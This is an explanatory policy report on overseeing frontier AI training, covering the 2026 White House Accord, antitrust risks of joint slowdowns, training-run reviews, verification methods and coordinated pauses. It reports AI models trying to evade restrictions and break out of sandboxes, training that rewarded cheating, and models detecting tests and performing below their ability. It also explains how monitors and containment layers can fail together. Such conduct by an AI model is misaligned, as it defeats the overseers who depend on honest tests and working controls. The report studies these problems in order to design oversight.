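While SAFA was still being planned, the companies made a separate promise to the government. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

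- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and stop them getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Unlike the planned standards body, the Accord explicitly covers training. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the Accord's commitment to monitor models "during training and deployment". The Accord also has a wider membership than SAFA. Zuckerberg, who had opposed a new regulator, called it "a significant positive step".

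He may have found the Accord easier to accept because it leaves each company in charge of itself. Each company hires its own auditor, which reports to the company's board. The companies also agreed to meet and work on common standards, but the Accord doesn't set a shared limit on training or specify what happens to a company that fails an audit. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement, although according to its text it may one day make sense to turn its measures into law.

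The Accord had little detail for its first two months. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

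These deadlines are useful because outsiders can check some of them. They can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, though it is much harder to tell whether the auditor saw enough of a training run to say anything useful. Earlier promises to the White House lost some of their force when the government changed. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would stick to the safety commitments they had made under President Biden, and only some explicitly said they would. The companies had made some progress on testing and security by then, but the commitments contained few explicit rules, so it was hard to say who had kept them.

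### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

The Accord creates few problems under competition law because each company controls its own conduct. An agreement among rivals to train more slowly would create more. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A criminal breach can bring a fine of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. Customers and competitors who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

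Courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their purpose, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit production. For most other agreements, judges apply a "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. AI developers compete largely by releasing better models sooner. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, therefore warns that courts could see a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

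The US government has treated slower innovation as a harm before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting anything and agreed to stop the conduct. The moral case is very different for AI developers, who would be delaying a danger rather than a safety improvement, as the carmakers allegedly did. But the legal theory is close, because both cases involve rivals agreeing not to compete in research.

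Developers would reply that their agreement was for public safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges could kill people.

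The Court did not decide whether this was true. It held that under the rule of reason, a court may consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not the argument that competition itself is dangerous. The judges wrote that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". They added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would in effect repeal the Act, and that an industry with special reasons to avoid competition should take them to Congress.

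This is a problem for a joint slowdown, because the main argument for one is that competition is making AI development unsafe. No court has ruled on an agreement like this, and a judge might accept the developers' argument that a narrow one was needed to make a new product safe enough to sell. The Court also said that ethical rules can be lawful if they promote competition, for example by preventing deception. But a company lawyer would be taking a serious risk by approving a training limit based on these arguments.

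The risk varies a good deal with what the companies agree to do. The estimates below are rough, because much depends on the details.

| What the companies might do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Decide separately to slow down, with no understanding between them | Low; the law prohibits agreements, not similar decisions |
| Lobby together for a law that limits everyone | Low; the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961 |
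| Warn one another about attacks and flaws | Low, if they leave out commercial plans |
| Write a common safety test | Moderate; lower if rivals and outsiders have a fair say |
| Refuse to deal with companies that fail the test | High, especially if competitors control the test |
| Agree to limit compute or the pace of development | Highest |

The conduct in the first row carries more legal risk than it appears to. A company may say publicly that it would slow down if its rivals did, but a court could treat an exchange of such statements as evidence of an agreement. Developers could therefore get into legal trouble for giving one another the reassurance they would need to escape the prisoner's dilemma.

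### What protects a standards body

Competitors often write common standards for products such as plugs and fire doors. Courts usually accept this because buyers benefit from products that are safe and work together. They are more suspicious when companies use a standard to exclude a rival.

In 1980 a private association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. American makers of steel pipe feared the competition and argued that plastic pipe was a fire risk. They recruited 230 new members to the association, paid for them to attend its annual meeting and narrowly defeated the proposal. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a steel company. It said that private standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and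 a procedure that prevents biased members from taking control. Hassabis's independent majority would help a standards body meet this test.

Congress has added some protection through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards organisations. If an organisation notifies the government of its activities, anyone who sues it can recover only their actual losses, instead of three times as much. To qualify, a standards organisation needs open and balanced procedures and an appeals process. The Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. It also generally doesn't protect a research venture that restricts its members' other research, as a joint limit on training would.

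FINRA is better protected from antitrust claims because the SEC oversees it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that investors could not use the Sherman Act to challenge fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. In 1963 the Court had ruled against the exchange over a decision that the SEC had no power to review. A SAFA without government oversight would be closer to the 1963 case. The three companies made their body easier to start by dropping government oversight, but they also gave up the strongest legal argument for letting it coordinate a slowdown.

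### The exemptions on offer

Amodei asked for a waiver that would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the waiver as narrow and meant for safety measures. By October, however, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that Koenig (2026) calls broad in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

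The size of the exemption matters because OpenAI doesn't think the companies need one to work on safety. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said so in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Current and former officials mostly agree. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety, so it needs no exemption.

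Much of this disagreement comes from people using "safety" to mean different things. Lehane and Kanter are probably right about shared tests and warnings, but that doesn't settle whether rivals could agree to train more slowly, which is what Amodei was asking about.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* discusses options that would not need a new law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, and they could publish a similar statement about AI. But the 2014 statement covered information such as the signs of an attack, and it offers little guidance on agreements about output, pace or release dates.

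Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. Stanley Woodward, who leads the antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. A letter would reassure the companies, but it would not stop a state, a customer or a rival from suing. A joint slowdown could also break competition law in Europe, where an American letter would have no legal force.

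Companies also have little general guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on when competitors may work together. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics, suggested that joint research should be presumed safe under competition law if the participants have less than 25% of the market. This would help small companies but probably not the leaders, who are the ones that would need to slow down.

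An act of Congress would give the most certainty, and the Supreme Court pointed to that route in 1978. Congress could exempt only a defined kind of agreement, such as a six-month cap on compute, require a government agency to approve and monitor it, and set an end date for the exemption. This would answer part of Ferguson's objection, because the public could see what the companies had agreed and the agency could stop them from adding terms about prices or customers. But a Congress willing to pass such a law might prefer to limit training directly, and then the companies would not need an exemption.

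### The case for an industry body

Supporters of a body like SAFA can point out that the alternatives are slow or do not exist. The White House abandoned its plan, and Congress has made little progress. The developers employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models and can pay for the compute. A private body could change its tests every quarter, much faster than a legislature could amend a statute. If it worked, a government could later adopt its rules, as NIH did with the Asilomar statement in 1975.

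Hassabis's plan would also be less arbitrary than what happened to Fable 5, when officials used export controls to shut down two models without an agreed test. Developers would know in advance what tests their models had to pass, although the government could still surprise them by imposing export controls.

Several of these points support a standards body without supporting self-regulation. Council on Foreign Relations analysts thought a body on FINRA's model could work but saw problems in letting the industry pay for its own evaluators. They compared this arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose products they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also worried that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

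### The case for a statutory agency

Amodei agrees that someone should test models before release, but he wants a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe ones, modeled on the agency that certifies aircraft. Such an agency could demand documents about a training run and act against a company that refused to join a voluntary body, and nobody could accuse it of being a cartel. Wheeler adds that a process that includes only companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover to appear to be doing something".

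Australia has gone furthest in this direction among the countries affected by this year's incidents. On 10 November, after reviewing an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website, it announced that it would legislate for a frontier AI regulator with "significant penalties". Developers that operate in Australia would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, report incidents quickly and maintain security controls throughout development. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published a draft law, set a start date or said which models the law would cover. Australia has no frontier developer of its own, so its main penalty would be to keep a company out of a fairly small market.

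An agency would also have weaknesses, because it would have to compete with the developers for staff and a president could direct it for political reasons. Sriram Krishnan, who was the White House's senior AI adviser until June, said there "will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. He was later on the list of possible chief executives for SAFA.

### Cartels and regulatory capture

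Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser and still advises him informally, has been making this accusation since before SAFA existed. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He argues that large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing that small ones can't, so companies that are already ahead have a reason to exaggerate the danger and then ask for rules.

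Sacks also thinks requiring approval for models would help China. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models. He called this "concerning" and blamed it on America "tying itself in knots", partly through demands for government approval. How much a month's review would matter depends on the size of the American lead, which is disputed.

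In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". His complaint is hard to dismiss because SAFA's three founders would decide what counts as a frontier model and who is qualified to audit one. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. The leading companies also have financial ties, since Google is a major investor in Anthropic and Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI.

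Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, worries more about democracy than about start-ups. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centres, saying it would give democracy a chance to catch up with a technology that a few billionaires were pushing forward. Sanders wants AI to slow down, so he is not playing down the danger. From his point of view, a private agreement would leave the same few people in charge of the pace, and workers and voters would have no say in when the agreement ended.

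The usual reply to the capture objection is that Hassabis's plan exempts start-ups, which The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* also discusses. The exemption would protect a company only while it was small. Once it caught up with the leaders, it would have to submit its best model to a body that its competitors paid for. Hassabis's remark about prestige suggests another problem. If customers came to see SAFA's tests as a mark of quality, an exempt company that didn't take them could lose business.

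Open models would be at a further disadvantage. Hassabis wants developers to fix serious flaws after release, but once a company has published a model for download, it can't make anyone install the correction. A strict rule requiring such fixes could be justified on safety grounds and still favour companies that keep their models private, so the motives of the people who propose a rule are a poor guide to whether it is sensible.

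Which companies a rule burdens most is a better guide to its purpose. A rule that falls mainly on the largest training runs would be an odd choice for leading companies that only wanted to hurt smaller rivals. A fixed fee or a long certification process would fit the cartel theory much better. A joint cap on the pace of development is harder to classify, because it would cost the leading companies revenue but might also preserve their lead.

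Council on Foreign Relations analysts suggested reducing the conflict of interest by having AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, the most expensive part, while only neutral sources pay the people who decide what "safe" means. The US government is an obvious neutral source, but so far it has told the companies to agree among themselves first.

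## Reviewing and checking a single training run

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would mostly deal with models nearly ready for release. To prevent something like the Hugging Face break-in, reviewers would have to start before training and keep checking until the run ended. No developer currently needs outside approval to train a model, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that leading developers' own policies already include tests during training and before and after release, as well as conditions for halting development.

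### An illustrative review

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A developer plans to pretrain a model on 150,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip averages 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, pretraining will take about 10²⁷ FLOP and, at $3 per chip per hour, cost about $1.1 billion. The developer will then use another 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, during which AI agents will attempt 5 million tasks that involve writing code and using tools.

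Eight weeks before the start, the developer submits a file that contains:

- the compute it plans to use, and the data centres that will supply it;
- a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and how staff made the forecast;
- the reinforcement learning tasks, with the tools and networks the agents could reach;
- how much of the research and code for the run came from AI systems;
- incidents in earlier runs, including any that nobody has explained;
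- the results that would make the developer stop, and the names of the people who can order it.

A safety team that doesn't report to the head of training reads the file first. Five outside reviewers then read it at the developer's offices, much as NIH's reviewers made a second assessment after a university's own committee had made the first. Government specialists handle anything classified, such as tests of weapons knowledge.

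Developers carry out many runs, so most should need only a short form. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, similarly starts with preliminary tests that take little effort and adds stricter measures at higher thresholds. In this example, a run gets a full review if it uses more than three times the compute of the developer's previous largest run, if the forecast puts the model above a danger threshold, if agents will run code, or if an earlier incident remains unexplained. This run uses only twice the compute of the last one, but its agents will run code, so it gets a full review. The reviewers also learn that the previous model tried to get around its restrictions in one in every 2,000 tasks.

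They approve pretraining and postpone their decision on reinforcement learning. They also set conditions. Total compute must stay below 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the agents' machines must have no route to the internet, and the developer must keep complete logs. Training must stop if attempts to evade restrictions exceed one in 1,000 tasks. The finished model must also pass tests, and perhaps go through a waiting period, before it helps build its successor.

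| When | What reviewers check | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The file, and a rehearsal of the shutdown | Pretraining goes ahead |
| Day 25 | Whether the model's abilities match the forecast | It is slightly ahead, and the run continues |
| Day 100 | Tests for dangerous abilities; the isolation of the agents' machines | Reviewers find a route to the internet, and closing it takes two weeks |
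| After every 500,000 agent tasks | How often agents try to evade restrictions | After 2 million tasks the rate reaches one in 400, and training stops |

The developer discovers that one group of tasks has been rewarding cheating. It removes those tasks and restarts from a copy of the model saved before the rate went up. OpenAI's investigators found a similar pattern after the Hugging Face break-in. Reviewers who looked only at the plan and the finished model would probably have missed it.

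The chips cost almost $11 million a day at $3 an hour each, so a two-week delay could waste about $150 million if the developer has no other use for them. In the example, the engineer on duty, the head of safety or any three of the five outside reviewers can stop the run, and only a board committee can restart it. The outside reviewers' power to stop the run is the least realistic part of the example.

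### Deciding which runs are high-risk

Compute is the easiest trigger to use, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute to tests of dangerous abilities because it is objective, available early, and doesn't require anyone to have thought of every danger in advance. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that they will. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts compute used for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

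Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only an eighth as much in two years, well below California's threshold. As budgets grow, more ordinary models also exceed the threshold, and reviewers have to spend time on them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly and lower it when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The European Commission can change its threshold without a full parliamentary vote.

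A developer could also evade the threshold by splitting the work into several runs, or by training a new model on the output of an existing one, which takes much less compute. Preventing this would make the threshold much more complicated, because the rule would have to count all the compute that contributed to a model, including some that was used for earlier models.

Thresholds based on measured capabilities are closer to what people worry about, but reviewers can't test a model before training starts. They have to rely on forecasts at first and then test partly trained versions. A developer that wants a low score can test carelessly, for example by giving the model too few attempts or no tools, and some models can detect a test and perform below their ability.

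Tests also stop being informative once models do too well on them. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic admitted its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's tests of autonomy had already saturated by February, so Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace entry-level researchers mainly by surveying 16 employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options.

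The choice of test can change the result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored just 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. That gap is about a month of progress. But he saw a big jump on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guessed that Anthropic had not bothered to give an internal research model a wide range of general skills. A threshold on the general index could therefore miss the kind of model most likely to speed up AI research.

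A body could instead set a threshold on the share of research that AI does, but measures of this share differ widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal polls, employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR thought that models were improving only about twice as fast.

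A developer could stay under a limit on AI's share of research by having a person approve each result and calling the AI's work "assistance". The share will also get harder to measure as fewer researchers remember how long a project takes without AI. A threshold set at full automation would come too late. METR pointed out in its review of Anthropic's February report that AI could speed up research substantially before then.

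All three measures have serious flaws, but in different ways. A reasonable compromise is to use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must submit a file, then use the other two measures and the details of the training plan to pick the runs that need a full review.

### Safety cases before there is a model

For a high-risk run, the developer would have to write a safety case that persuades reviewers that training can go ahead. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended them from deploying an AI system to developing one, including training.

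In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. This would go further than its published governance framework, under which it assesses the risks of released models but assesses those of internal models only "in some cases".

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished, among others, between the argument that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe and the argument that outside controls would prevent one. Before training, a developer can support the first argument only with forecasts. It can support the second with direct evidence, because the computers, monitoring software and staff already exist. That evidence could include:

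- how the previous model behaved, and what happened in small trial versions of the planned training;
- attempts by hired hackers, and by current models, to get out of the agents' machines;
- the share of simulated break-ins that the monitoring software notices;
- how long staff take to shut everything down in a rehearsal.

The illustrative run shows how good the controls need to be. If the new model tried to get around its restrictions as often as the previous model did, once in every 2,000 tasks, it would make about 2,500 attempts over 5 million tasks. Monitoring software that caught 99% of them would miss 25. A second barrier that stopped 99% of those would let through one attempt every four runs on average, but only if the two barriers failed independently. The UN panel found that several layers of protection had failed together at OpenAI, so a developer would have to explain why its own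 layers wouldn't fail together.

Even if the previous model made no such attempts in 1,000 test tasks, that would be weak evidence. By a standard statistical rule, its true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, which would mean about 15,000 attempts over 5 million tasks.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had been flying for 30 years. An AI developer that has finished dozens of runs without a disaster could easily make the same mistake. Outside reviewers would help most by looking for evidence against the developer's conclusion. The developer would need to update its argument whenever the model turned out differently from the forecast.

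### Checking that a developer keeps its promises

Approving a plan for a training run achieves little if the developer can secretly depart from it. Methods for checking whether the developer followed the plan differ in what they detect and how many trade secrets they expose.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Trade secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Changes of plan, ignored warnings, weak controls | Projects that staff hide from them | Many, including training methods and unreleased results |
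| Internal records | Compute used, incidents, who approved what | Anything staff left out or altered | Many, though inspectors can read them on site |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Problems staff don't notice or are afraid to report | Unpredictable |
| Data-centre monitoring | Large undeclared sites, unusual power use | What the chips are computing | Few |
| Chip monitoring | Undeclared runs, compute above a cap | Unregistered chips | Few to many, depending on the design |

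Embedded evaluators have only just started work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools, but the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Abdullahi wrote that the arrangement raised questions about independence and transparency (*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thought the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access. Six people can't follow everything that thousands of employees do, so their usefulness will depend on which meetings and logs they choose to look at.

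Records let evaluators check a training run afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record each important decision before acting on it, along with who made it and any objections. A supervisor would see the full record, and the public would get a summary. Records about compute are harder to fake because inspectors can compare them with the hardware. If the illustrative developer declared a run on 150,000 chips but had 190,000 on the site, it would have to explain what the other 40,000 were used for.

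Whistleblowers can reveal what managers have kept out of the records. At Peach Bottom, the General Electric engineers who went to the NRC did more to expose sleeping operators than years of inspections had. California's law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from AI, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage them. But employees can report a breach only if there is a clear rule. When Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that developers were "gambling with our lives". He was criticising the whole race, and he couldn't accuse anyone of breaking a shared limit on training because there wasn't one.

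Data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips are hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. But the images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of advanced chips and identity checks on buyers. They also discuss hardware that would enforce a FLOP limit or need regular permission to keep running. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, are not ready for use.

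In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, described a method that would reveal more about training. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the fingerprints matched. If a developer secretly used 2% of its 150,000 chips for another run, inspectors who checked just 150 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This calculation assumes that every secret chip is in the registry and that nobody can tamper with the fingerprints. Inspectors could do the checks inside the developer's data centre, so the model would not need to leave the building.

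*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combined such ideas into six largely independent layers. They include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. The report also warned that many of these technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

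American companies could start using embedded evaluators and records now. These would be much harder to use between the United States and China, since neither government is likely to let the other's experts read its leading developers' research. Chip monitoring would suit that case better, but it needs the most technical work.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn if a developer cooperates. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed a case about sabotage risks that Anthropic had already written. In 2026, METR investigated a question of its own, whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this project was separate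 from the new embedded evaluators and had begun well before them.

METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Passages in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describe what they saw, including:

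- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- data on training compute and on the efficiency of training methods;
- staff numbers and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys and documents about work that AI had done by itself.

They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

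METR mainly compared how fast scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that they were rising 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the employees' estimates of their own productivity as very weak evidence.

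METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which may be where AI has improved most. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. A doubling is a reasonable best guess, but a rule that depended on whether the figure was above two would rest on very uncertain evidence.

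In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

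Anthropic had shared its doubts with METR, but its public account was more reassuring than its private one. Readers could not have known that without a reviewer who had seen both, which is a good argument for outside access.

The review's main weakness was that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It reported that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

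His concern is reasonable, since followers can copy the leaders' methods cheaply. But the explanation also suits the company's commercial interests, and the public cannot tell how much of the missing material was dangerous. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full report of about 100 pages. A less confrontational option would be to let a second evaluator or a government agency read it in confidence and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

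The review was also slow compared with the work it examined. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. METR was therefore inside the company when both runs ended, but it published its findings only afterward. It had set out to measure a trend and had no role in approving either run. A review of a single run would need more staff, a narrower question and answers within days.

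### Can any reviewer stop a run?

METR had no power to stop a run at Anthropic, whatever it found. It therefore lacked what Rosenbacke and colleagues call control, the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. Later in November, Anthropic chose on its own to delay pretraining its latest model. Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, according to WPXI.

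Governments have somewhat more power. The EU can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market, but its rules don't require anyone to get permission before a run. In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei asked for mandatory tests by government agencies or evaluators they license. He also wanted the law to block the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. If Congress passed such a law, an American reviewer's objection could have legal force for the first time.

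A developer could give outsiders this power sooner by contract. It could agree, for instance, to let its evaluators halt a run for 14 days while they examine the logs, and to publish its reasons if it restarts the run against their advice. Each developer could sign such a contract separately, which would carry much less legal risk than an agreement among rivals to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the power to stop a run tested under independent observation, because a developer that has never used it can't be sure it works. They compare this power to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line without fear of punishment.

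Even with a contract, the developer could refuse to renew it, and evaluators who depended on the company's goodwill for access might hesitate to order a delay that cost $150 million. That cost would matter less if the agreement ran for several years, named the people who could order a stop, and made the developer pay a large penalty for ignoring them. But the developer would have to accept those terms before it knew which runs they might interrupt.

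## Pausing training, alone or together

Even if a developer let evaluators stop its training runs, it would still be pausing alone. In a coordinated pause, several developers would halt the same kind of work because one of them had found a danger. AI developers have not yet managed a coordinated pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training in 2026, and their leaders then proposed rules for all frontier developers.

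### How a coordinated pause would work

If a developer discovered, as OpenAI did, that a training run had been rewarding agents for cheating, it would stop the run and tell its rivals what it had found. They would stop any training that might teach their own models the same behaviour. All the developers would restart after meeting conditions they had accepted in advance.

Each step is difficult. The warning has to be specific enough for rivals to recognise the problem, but training methods are trade secrets. A narrow definition of the affected training would let rivals carry on almost as before, while a broad one could stop most work at the frontier. If the conditions for restarting are vague, the first company to declare them met gets a head start.

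Pausing together would also give developers less reason to avoid finding dangers. A developer that has to pause alone after a failed test falls behind its rivals, so it has a reason to test less rigorously. If its rivals pause too, it keeps its position. But the rivals would be delayed by a problem in someone else's model, so they would probably dispute the result unless they had already agreed on the test.

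Dario Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a system in which a model that reached a set level of capability could not advance or go on sale until its developer showed evidence of specific safety properties. Work would stop by default, so nobody would have to call a halt.

There are several ways to get rivals to stop, and each has a weakness:

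- A developer can announce its own pause and hope that others follow. This is quick and carries little legal risk, but rivals can ignore it.
- Developers can promise one another in advance that they will stop. Someone then has to check that they do, and a joint limit on training is the kind of agreement most likely to break competition law.
- A government can require them to stop. A law would cover companies that refused to sign anything, but it would take time to pass and would not bind developers abroad. A great deal would also depend on the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei has written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

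### The 2017 principles and the 2023 letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and executives to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The attendees produced 23 voluntary principles. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that AI systems designed to improve themselves should be under strict control. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) criticises many of the principles as vague and inconsistent. They also set no threshold and named nobody to judge whether a company had followed them, so a signatory risked very little by agreeing.

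In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute made a more definite request in an open letter. It called on all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

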